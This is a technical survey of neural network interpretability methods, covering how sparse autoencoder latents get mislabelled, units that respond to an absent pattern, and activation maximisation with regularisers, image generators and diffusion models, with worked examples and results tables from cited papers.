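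A label can fit a latent's activating examples and still misdescribe what activates it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an existing label linked to third-person singular verbs, but that actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is such a verb, every activating example fitted the label, but new text written to match the label failed to activate the latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", perhaps because its examples included many Italian researchers.

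The problem is serious for abstract labels such as "reasoning". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Reasoning text also contains characteristic words such as "wait" and "but", so the researchers inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents then fired. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them, or reworded reasoning text so that they stopped firing. No candidate met the researchers' full definition of a reasoning feature.

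That definition is strict, since it requires that wording have no effect on a latent. The insertions show only that the words are enough to activate a latent, and some latents might respond to reasoning as well. But the results do show that we can't conclude a latent detects reasoning just because it fires on reasoning text.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might capture the words more readily than the reasoning. Suppose reasoning adds two things to a layer's activations: a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, and a varied remainder, also of total size about 1, spread over 100 other directions, so about 0.1 in each. In their simplified autoencoder, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every entry by λ/2, and any entry smaller than that becomes zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, while a typical entry of 0.1 disappears. On average, at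 most about 5% of the remainder's squared size survives. Real training is more complicated, so this mechanism is possible, but the calculation doesn't show that it occurs in practice.

Researchers who use only real data can look for inputs that have one property without the other, such as a shaggy carpet or a sentence about a bus stop that contains "wait". When a corpus has none, they can change one property of an input and keep the other, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do with attributes of images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Both approaches require somebody to suspect the second property first. For example, researchers would have to wonder whether "dog" was the wrong label before they thought to search for carpets.

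### Units that respond to an absence

Top-activating examples also cannot show that a unit's activation depends on a pattern being absent. The made-up fur unit's top photographs contain no water, but they also contain no bicycles, snow or trumpets, so a reader cannot tell from them that the absence of water is the one that matters.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an *encoded absence*. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a pattern c in an input x if adding the pattern lowers the activation:

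s(x with c) < s(x without c)

Such a unit needs both a negative weight from something that detects c and a source of positive activation that c can reduce. The source may be another pattern, like fur, or a constant.

In one experiment, a tiny network learned to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among red and blue ones. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Its top-activating patches showed red and blue pixels, which appear in both classes, so they don't explain the decision. Its lowest-activating patch showed a green pixel, the feature that distinguishes the classes.

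Hesse and colleagues looked at the lowest-ranked patches as well as the highest, and kept negative values. A low score is ambiguous because a patch might suppress the unit or might simply lack whatever excites it, such as fur. To distinguish these cases, they pasted patches into real images that already activated the unit strongly. A suppressing patch should reduce the activation more than other patches of the same size do, while a patch that merely lacks fur should not.

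They took the 100 highest-activating ImageNet images for each channel in the last layer of two image classifiers, and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The average activations were:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One of the highest-activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One of the lowest-activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Compared with random patches, the lowest-activating patches had a significant effect in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. One suppressing pattern is enough to satisfy the definition, which makes these high counts less surprising. The size of the drop is more informative, and it was much smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50.

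An older method, by Mu and Andreas, describes units with logical rules based on where activations and labelled objects overlap in a dataset. These rules can include "not", but patches showing the "not" objects lowered activations no more than random patches did. An object can therefore be missing from a unit's examples without suppressing the unit, which is another example of the problem of correlated properties.

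In the examples that Hesse and colleagues examined, a channel that helped to identify one class was often suppressed by features of a similar class, so the absence of those features helped to distinguish the two. One channel responded to border collies and was inhibited by patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The researchers chose three clear patches from eight candidates for each illustration and acknowledge that the full sets are more mixed.

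The effect of suppression on the network's final answers is harder to measure, because a patch that suppresses some neurons can also be positive evidence for a class, as a patch of a Leonberger is for "Leonberger". Pasting eight of the lowest-activating patches around the edge of an image changed ResNet-50's classification 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that only suppression remained, the lowest-activating patches changed the classification 8.2% of the time and random patches 3.5%. Suppression therefore affects decisions but accounts for little of the 84%.

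A network's use of a missing feature as evidence can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction taught the network not to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. However, the network still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch. Correcting for the missing patch as well raised this to 43%.

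Low-activating examples also come from a corpus, so they share the weaknesses of high-activating ones. They cannot include a pattern that the corpus lacks, and they don't isolate the cause of a drop in activation. For example, a patch of a Leonberger contains a snout, fur and a background, any of which might be responsible.

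## How is an image optimised to activate a unit?

Every probing input so far, including the pasted patches, came from a corpus. An optimisation program instead builds an image from the network's response.

### The search

The program starts from random noise and computes the gradient of s(x), a list with one slope for every number in the image. Each slope gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number increased slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass through the network yields all their slopes. The program then changes every number a little in its uphill direction and repeats the process:

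new x = x + ε · ∂s/∂x

The constant ε sets the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay frozen and only the image changes. The program stops after a fixed number of steps, usually hundreds or thousands, or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

The made-up fur unit, s = max(0, 3f + 5h − 2a), shows the search on a small scale, with its three quantities standing in for pixels. Wherever the activation is above zero, the slopes are 3 for fur, 5 for the fine pixel pattern and −2 for water. With ε = 0.1, and each quantity kept between 0 and 1, the search runs like this:

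| Step | f (fur) | h (pixel pattern) | a (water) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |

The pixel pattern reaches its limit before the fur does because its slope is steeper. If the starting image had contained much more water, the activation and every slope would have been zero, so the search could not have begun. One solution is to maximise the sum inside the brackets, before the formula replaces negative values with zero.

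Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method, activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They studied small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. The search can stop at a local maximum, so they ran it from nine different noise images. To their surprise, most runs led to roughly the same pattern. With patches 20 pixels wide, however, the runs no longer converged on a single best image.

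### The objective

Most later work maximises a combination of two terms:

s(x) − λR(x)

The regulariser, R(x), is large for images the researcher wants to avoid. The constant λ sets how much activation the program trades for a smaller R(x). The earlier search that maximised s − 6h was an example, with R = h and λ = 6.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the sum of the squared pixel values as R in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Pixel values need some limit because in many networks the activation grows in proportion to the image's contrast, so the program could keep raising the activation by increasing the contrast, without finding a better pattern. Erhan and colleagues instead rescaled the pixel values after every step so that the image's norm matched the average norm of the training examples. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015),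 Mahendran and Vedaldi combined a penalty with a strict limit, because with the limit alone many pixels went to the extreme values.

An optimised image is a compromise between the unit's response and the researcher's preferences, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the regulariser R and its weight λ.

### Choosing what to maximise

The program can maximise any number that the network computes, as long as it has a gradient.

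| Target | Number to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | Its activation at one position in the image |
| A channel | The average activation over all positions |
| A direction | A weighted sum of several neurons' activations |
| A class score | The network's evidence for one class, before the softmax |
| A class probability | The share of the total that the softmax gives to that class |

The channel target averages activation over positions, which favours images that repeat a pattern, so a channel's image often shows one pattern repeated throughout. *Feature Visualization* used this target for most of its images. It also optimised an image for the sum of two neurons, one that responded to black-and-white images and one that responded to mosaics, and the result was a black-and-white mosaic. To study a new direction such as this sum, a researcher only has to optimise another image, whereas finding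 the direction's top real examples may require another pass over the whole corpus.

The same method works for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because the gradient can also pass through the encoder. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimised an image to activate the latent most strongly associated with golf balls in a small image classifier. Circular shapes emerged from the noise, followed by a dimpled texture. Flovik had already linked the latent to golf balls using real photographs, so the optimised image only confirmed an existing label.

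The softmax is the final calculation in a classifier, which turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

Suppose a network has two classes, dog and cat, and both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the dog score to 4 brings the probability of "dog" to 0.88, but so does lowering the cat score to 0. A program that maximises the probability may therefore remove signs of a cat instead of adding signs of a dog. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score for this reason, and found that maximising the probability gave less distinct images. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from maximising scores, but suggests the reason may be that the softmax makes the search harder.

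Maximising a class's probability instead of its score also has an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the score of "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to raise the score of "impala" as well, perhaps even higher. Maximising the probability of "hartebeest" favours features that distinguish the two animals.

Bladon and Bent had a similar problem with their model of brain activity, because an image that activated one brain region usually activated its neighbours. They subtracted the average activation of the rest of the cortex from that of the target region. Of the seven regions they studied, five then had the highest activation when they were the target. But the image for the visual area V2 still activated the neighbouring area V1 more strongly than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for V3 activated V4 more strongly than V3 (0.251 against 0.179).

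### Why the plain search produces noise

Without a regulariser, optimisation usually produces high-frequency noise, meaning brightness or colour that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Researchers don't fully understand why, but the network's architecture is part of the cause.

In many image networks, a layer applies a small window of weights to the image, moving it several pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel in a row falls inside two windows and the others fall inside one. If the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large for the pixels in two windows. In two dimensions the difference can be fourfold, so a single optimisation step from a plain grey image produces a grid. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven overlap.

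Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area, so only the pixels that contributed to that value receive a gradient. This adds noise that is less regular. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more high-frequency noise in the gradients of networks with max pooling than in those with average pooling.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively offer another explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. The first layer of an image network contains detectors for both broad and fine edges. In one experiment, the five detectors for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five detectors for the finest. For both kinds to influence the next layer equally, the fine detectors would need weights about 17 times as large. A small change in fine detail would then have a large effect on the target unit's activation, so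 the gradient would favour such changes.

Under either explanation, the noise does raise the activation. But it may reflect how the network processes pixels in general, and so be of little use for understanding the particular unit.

### Penalties on fine detail

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation adds up the sizes of these differences:

TV(x) = Σ √((x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² + (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])²)

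A common alternative adds up their squares instead. A row of four pixels shows how the two penalties differ.

| Row of pixels | Pattern | Total variation | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Sharp edge | 1 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | Gradual change | 1 | ⅓ |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | Fine stripes | 3 | 3 |

Both penalties are highest for fine stripes, so they reduce noise. Total variation penalises a sharp edge and a gradual change equally, so it allows sharp edges and tends to produce flat patches of colour. The squared penalty is lower for the gradual change, so it blurs edges. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph from a network's activations, ordinary total variation left isolated spikes. A version closer to the squared penalty removed the spikes but made the picture blurrier.

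*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) explains that blurring the image slightly after every step has much the same effect as the squared penalty. Blurring also removes real edges. A bilateral filter preserves more of them because it smooths within an area but not across its borders. All these methods can suppress real texture. Fur consists largely of fine light and dark lines, so a strong penalty could remove the pattern that activates the fur unit.

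A program can also blur the gradient instead of the image. This blurs each change only once, whereas blurring the image blurs earlier changes again at every step. Fine detail can therefore still build up if the gradient keeps reinforcing it.

The choice between blurring the gradient and blurring the image can affect what an optimised image seems to show. Baust and colleagues optimised images for the class "king crab". Blurring the gradient produced only fine details, while blurring the image also produced larger shapes, including people holding the crab, as in many of the training photographs. Someone who used only gradient blurring could have missed that the network associates people with king crabs.

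Researchers often choose the regularisers' settings by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings for four regularisers and kept four combinations that gave recognisable images in different styles. This is a sensible way to get clear pictures, but it makes their clarity weak evidence that the network represents objects as people do.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of size

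Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each step, which researchers call jitter. The program then looks for an image that works well on average over many positions:

maximise the average over τ of s(x shifted by τ)

The optimiser draws a new random shift τ at every step instead of calculating the whole average. Suppose fine stripes raise the activation by 1 when aligned with the network's grid and lower it by 1 when one pixel out of place. If both positions are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel on average. Such a small shift barely changes the network's response to a broad patch of fur, so the fur's effect remains.

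At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

These changes suppress patterns whose effect depends on exact position, size or angle, including some that a neuron really does respond to. For example, the curve neuron described earlier responds to curves at a particular angle. A rotation of 5 degrees should do little harm, but much larger rotations would favour an image that activates the neuron at every angle, such as a circle, and hide which angle it responds to. Large shifts could move a pattern out of the small area of the image that affects a single neuron.

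Some methods explain a network's response by averaging gradients over altered copies of an input. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that averaging makes the explanation clearer but may make it less faithful to the original network.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones that change with every pixel. A program can adjust the strengths of these waves, called Fourier coefficients, instead of the pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural images, so the program also scales the waves to make an equal change in each coefficient affect a broad wave more than a fine one. Without this scaling, adjusting coefficients instead of pixels makes little difference to the result.

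Suppose the scale is 1 for fur, which stands in for broad waves here, and 0.1 for the fine pixel pattern. The scale applies twice, once in the slope of the coefficient and again when the program turns the coefficient back into an image. With plain gradient steps, the pattern therefore grows at 0.1² = 0.01 of its former speed. If the search starts from zero fur and zero pattern with ε = 0.1, fur rises by 0.3 per step and reaches 1 on the fourth step. The pattern is then only at 0.02, and the activation is 3.1. After 200 steps the pattern also reaches 1 and the activation is 8, as in the original search.

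The new coordinates change the path the search takes but not where the maximum is, so the result depends on when the program stops. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images were still changing when the program stopped, and the method reduced noise even without any other regulariser. The drawback is that real fine detail also appears late and may be missing from the final image.

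Colours need a similar correction. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program measures these correlations and optimises three uncorrelated colour values instead.

Bladon and Bent went further and left out the finest waves, using a 64-by-64 grid of coefficients for a 256-by-256-pixel image. In a separate test for the face region, they started at low resolution and added finer detail in stages. The ratio of the target's activation to the average of the other regions rose from 3.59 to 13.33, perhaps because the overall shape formed before the search could add noise. With greyscale images, however, the stages were not clearly better than using the coarse grid throughout.

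They also found that the image with the highest activation was not always the most face-like, and they recommend choosing a representative image by inspection. Choosing images this way can make a method look more reliable than it is. In their main figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had ever produced, although they disclose this in the caption.

### Finding more than one pattern

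Erhan and colleagues found that running the search again from new noise often gives nearly the same image. To find other patterns that activate a unit, *Feature Visualization* optimised several images at once and added a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them.

The program summarises each image by a table G. The entry for channels i and j is large if both are strongly active at the same places:

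G[i, j] = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j), summed over positions

Such a table captures the texture and style of an image but ignores where things are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and smaller when they differ. Maximising C together with the activations makes the set of images more varied but slightly lowers their activations.

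Using this technique, the researchers found that the apparent dog-head detector described earlier responds more broadly to fur texture. Another neuron's varied images included cats, foxes and cars, with no apparent common property, which showed that the neuron was polysemantic. In both cases, a person had to decide whether the images had anything in common.

The researchers warn that the diversity term can also mislead, because pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. For a neuron that responds to balls, the term produced several kinds of ball but did not separate footballs cleanly from golf or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference is best. A new object in one of the images is therefore tentative evidence about the unit and needs checking against real examples.

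### What optimisation adds to real examples

*Feature Visualization* makes two main arguments for optimisation. One, described earlier, is that it separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that only accompany them. Those causes can include things irrelevant to the object being recognised. The people in the king crab images, for example, have no bearing on whether something is a crab, but they apparently raise the network's score. Regularisers and the diversity term can also add or remove details for reasons unrelated to the unit.

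The other argument for optimisation is flexibility. A researcher can explore how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or track how a unit's optimised image changes during training, without relying on a corpus to contain suitable examples. The search can also minimise instead of maximise. For the fur unit, minimising the sum inside the brackets leads to f = 0, h = 0 and a = 1, an image of pure water with a sum of −2. The researcher would see at once that water inhibits the unit.

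Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose top nine photographs all showed dog faces. When they pointed a webcam at a flowery blanket, the channel responded to the flowers too, and the optimised images partly showed this response. A broader sample of photographs might also have revealed it, so this example is evidence against looking only at the top nine, not against using real examples in general.

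*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that real examples show variety better than optimised ones. A corpus contains inputs that activate a unit strongly, moderately and weakly, while optimisation usually gives one extreme image, or two if the researcher also minimises the activation. The diversity term adds more images, but they all still activate the unit close to its maximum.

### From 2009 to 2026

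Much of the work after Erhan and colleagues sought better regularisers. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and their images were just recognisable. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) added a slight blur after every step. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, and Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced jitter in the work that became known as DeepDream. *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined jitter and other random changes with Fourier coefficients.

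Researchers still use these techniques. *Hypersolid* (2026) reconstructs images from a network's activations using total variation, shifts of up to 32 pixels and a resolution that rises from 28 to 224 pixels. But *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce their own biases. These regularisers also control only simple properties such as smoothness, so an image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of pepper but no whole pepper. Other researchers have therefore replaced them with models that learn from real images what an image should look like.

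## How close to real images should an optimised image stay?

A model trained on photographs can draw a whole bell pepper instead of scattered pieces. But it may add a stalk because peppers usually have stalks, whether or not the network under study responds to them. Any rule or model that favours natural-looking images is a *prior*, and a stronger prior makes it harder to tell which parts of the image are there because the network responds to them.

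The two extremes are unconstrained optimisation, which has no prior, and dataset search, which accepts only existing images. Hand-made regularisers such as blurring are fairly close to unconstrained optimisation, and newer methods cover the range between these regularisers and real photographs.

### One formula for the whole range

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, describes this range in terms of probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of image x under the natural distribution. To explain a unit, a researcher draws images from a new distribution, q(x), which should favour high activations but otherwise stay close to p. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

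KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

This is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q favours images that are rare in real data.

Dataset search removes from p every image with s(x) at or below a threshold m and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. Taking the top nine images amounts to setting m high enough that only nine remain.

A soft constraint requires only that the *average* activation reach m. To find the q with the smallest divergence, we attach a multiplier β to the condition on the average and another, ν, to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each q(x) to zero gives

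log(q(x) / p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + ν = 0

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, q is the natural distribution. As β rises, q shifts towards images with higher activations, and in the limit only the image with the highest activation is left, which is the result of unconstrained optimisation.

Suppose only three images exist, and the made-up fur unit gives them activations of 0, 1 and 3. For β = 1, the formula multiplies their natural probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing by the total, 1.346, gives the probabilities in the table.

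| | Street, no fur | Coat with fur collar | Close-up of fur | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Natural distribution | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Cut at 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Soft constraint, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Soft constraint, β = 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Unpenalised optimisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

After the cut, 90% of the sample is the fur collar, which only just passes the threshold. Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 would remove the collar, whereas a small change in β changes the probabilities only slightly. The cut and the soft constraint with β = 1.39 have the same average activation, but the divergence from p is 2.30 for the cut and 1.02 for the soft constraint.

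The soft constraint has that advantage by definition, because it minimises the divergence, but this doesn't make its sample more informative. Nearly half of the sample is a street that does not activate the unit at all, so a researcher might well prefer the cut.

Optimisation with a regulariser fits the same scheme. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the highest peak of exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so exp(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x). A smoothness penalty, for example, in effect assumes that smoother images are more common. The peak can also be unlike a typical image. In random static that varies around grey, the most probable picture is plain grey, but a sample almost never looks like that.

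Nobody can write down p for real photographs, so every practical method needs a substitute for it.

### Searching an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The search leaves both networks frozen and changes only the code y:

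maximise s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient passes back from the unit through the picture and the generator, G, to the code. The program also limits each number in the code to roughly the range that real photographs produce.

The images were far more realistic than earlier ones, so the researchers tested whether the generator was responsible for everything in them. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For the first classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. Images made for the altered classes with the same generator showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, so the generator had not forced them to look normal.

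In another experiment, the researchers investigated why the optimised image for "school bus" often showed only part of a bus. Only about 2% of the training photographs showed a whole bus in a standard view, and they moved those photographs into a class of their own and trained a classifier again. The images for the new class showed whole buses, so the partial buses had probably resulted from the training photographs and not from a weakness of the generator.

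This evidence is good but does not cover every network. The classifiers trained on altered photographs shared CaffeNet's design, and the images became less clear for networks with other designs. Even for CaffeNet, the generator produced poor images of human and animal faces. An image may therefore lack a face either because the unit does not respond to faces or because the generator failed to produce one.

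### Fixing the strengths of the waves

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, chose a prior too simple to draw objects. Like *Feature Visualization*, their method, MACO, works with waves instead of pixels. Each wave has a strength, or magnitude, and a position, or phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases:

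x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

Here r contains the magnitudes, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The phases determine where the waves reinforce one another to form edges, and experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

*Feature Visualization*'s Fourier method produced images with far more fine detail than photographs when applied to a vision transformer. MACO prevents this by keeping the image's high-frequency components from growing stronger. It also adds random noise and crops the image at random before each optimisation step.

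This prior contains no specific objects, such as peppers or buses, but it still biases the image. It gives every image the same mixture of broad and fine waves, although a clear sky has little fine detail and fur has a lot. If a unit responds to clear sky, its optimised image will therefore have more fine detail than a real sky does.

Fel and colleagues also measured how much keeping images natural lowers their class score. With the full method, images for a vision transformer had an average class score of 5.12. When the researchers removed the random crops, the noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas, the score rose to 11.7, but the images' distance from real photographs of the class also rose, from 572 to 707 on the researchers' scale.

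Six other classifiers usually assigned MACO's images to the intended class. For images made from a ResNet, they did so 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the older Fourier method. This suggests the images contain features that many networks associate with the class. However, an image that revealed a quirk of one network would do badly on this test, even though finding such quirks is one reason to make such images.

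### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its activations in several layers resemble those of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. For a class, the references are 50 photographs of that class, and for a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most.

Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1, 9 and 2 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted activations of the reference images average 0, 1, 3 and 4. The program matches the values by rank, so the targets for the four positions are 3, 0, 4 and 1. It then changes the image to reduce the mean squared difference, which starts at (4 + 1 + 25 + 1) / 4 = 7.75. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere has too many high values, so this objective discourages repetition without dictating where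 patterns appear.

For inner neurons, the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. If a neuron responds to animals' ears and the reference patches also contain grass, the weighting should remove most of the grass.

The researchers generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared several methods. The results for ResNet-50 were:

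| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 69.1% of the real photographs. DeepInversion is an older method that also uses activation statistics. The distance compares activations in ResNet-50, so it favours methods that match such activations, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge.

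VITAL also did well on inner neurons, even though, unlike MACO, it does not try to maximise their activation. Across 90 inner neurons, a VITAL image produced a higher activation than one of the neuron's top 50 real images about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a MACO image.

In a study, 58 people gave high ratings to VITAL's images far more often than to those of the other methods, both for matching a class name and for matching an inner neuron's reference images. The second comparison is partly circular because VITAL had used reference images to make its pictures. When participants described class images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closest to the correct class. But photographs of the class had guided VITAL's images, so this result doesn't establish that the network uses everything the images show.

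A smaller study tested understanding of the network more directly by asking 42 people which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For four classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. VITAL's lead is much smaller here than in the table, and it was measured on few units.

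The reference images can also introduce errors. When the researchers added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9% of them, so its response alone would not have shown that the references were wrong. Similarly, if all the top patches for the fur unit show dogs, VITAL may draw a dog.

### Steering a diffusion model with words

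A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Many such models take a written prompt that determines what they draw. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, left a diffusion model frozen and optimised part of its prompt:

maximise the average over z of s(G(z, t))

G is now the diffusion model, z is the starting noise, and t is a list of numbers that acts as a made-up word. The program draws new noise at every step because otherwise it might find a word that works with only one sample of noise.

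Pennisi and colleagues argue that earlier generators could produce only images like their training data, which limited the biases a researcher could find. Diffusion models trained on images and text can produce a wider range of images. For the class "padlock", DiffExplainer produced patterned wood and no padlock, which suggests that the classifier treats wood as evidence of a padlock. The realistic prior could have hidden this mistake by adding a padlock to the image, but in this case it didn't.

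*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words because made-up ones mean nothing to a reader. It optimises an input to BERT, which fills the gaps in a sentence, and that sentence steers a diffusion model. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

In a comparison, 100 participants more often reported that DEXTER's images matched the areas that activated the classifier in meaning or context, and that DiffExplainer's images matched them in shape, texture or colour. Real words may make the subject clearer but capture less visual detail.

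Carnemolla and colleagues also generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how often the classifier recognised the class. For the 15 classes where they studied features of the object itself, the classifier recognised 88% of the images made with DEXTER's prompts and 86% of those made with the class name alone. For the other 15, where they studied incidental features such as backgrounds, the figures were 63% and 43%. The search therefore helped most where the classifier relied on something the class name did not mention.

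The diffusion model still fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Given the words "dog sled", it will probably draw snow, whether or not the classifier uses snow. Carnemolla and colleagues tested a related risk by starting some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The searches still found features of the right class. This shows that they can recover from a misleading starting word, but not that every detail in the final image matters to the classifier.

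Words also describe many sparse autoencoder latents poorly, because a latent may respond to a texture or shape that has no name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a test on a latent that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best image activated the latent to only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

### Steering a diffusion model with the activation

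EnergyDPS, the method introduced in that paper, removes the prompt and aims to sample directly from p(x) exp(βs(x)). A diffusion model trained on ImageNet takes the place of p. At each step the model estimates what the finished picture will look like, x̂, and the program calculates the unit's activation for that estimate. It then adds a small push to the ordinary step:

new x = ordinary denoising step + ζβ · ∂s(x̂)/∂x

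The constant ζ sets the step size. The same diffusion model works for any unit with a gradient, so researchers don't have to train anything for each latent. The samples only approximate the formula, partly because the program stops raising the activation once it passes a chosen limit.

Varying β can reveal more about a latent than a single extreme image does. For one latent, images with lower activations showed green surfaces and lines like a tennis court's. At higher activations a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied, so a researcher who saw only the strongest images would have missed the court.

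The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 latents from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations and arranged each method's four images per latent in a grid. Four people and two AI models described what the images in a grid had in common and rated how clear this was from 1 to 4, without being told which method had made the grid.

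| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, as the paper averages them | 2.92 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| Humans, average of all four | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The paper's average human scores match the averages of only three of its four raters. Including the fourth reverses the order of MACO and DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS stays well ahead. The raters also differed greatly in how much higher they scored EnergyDPS. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

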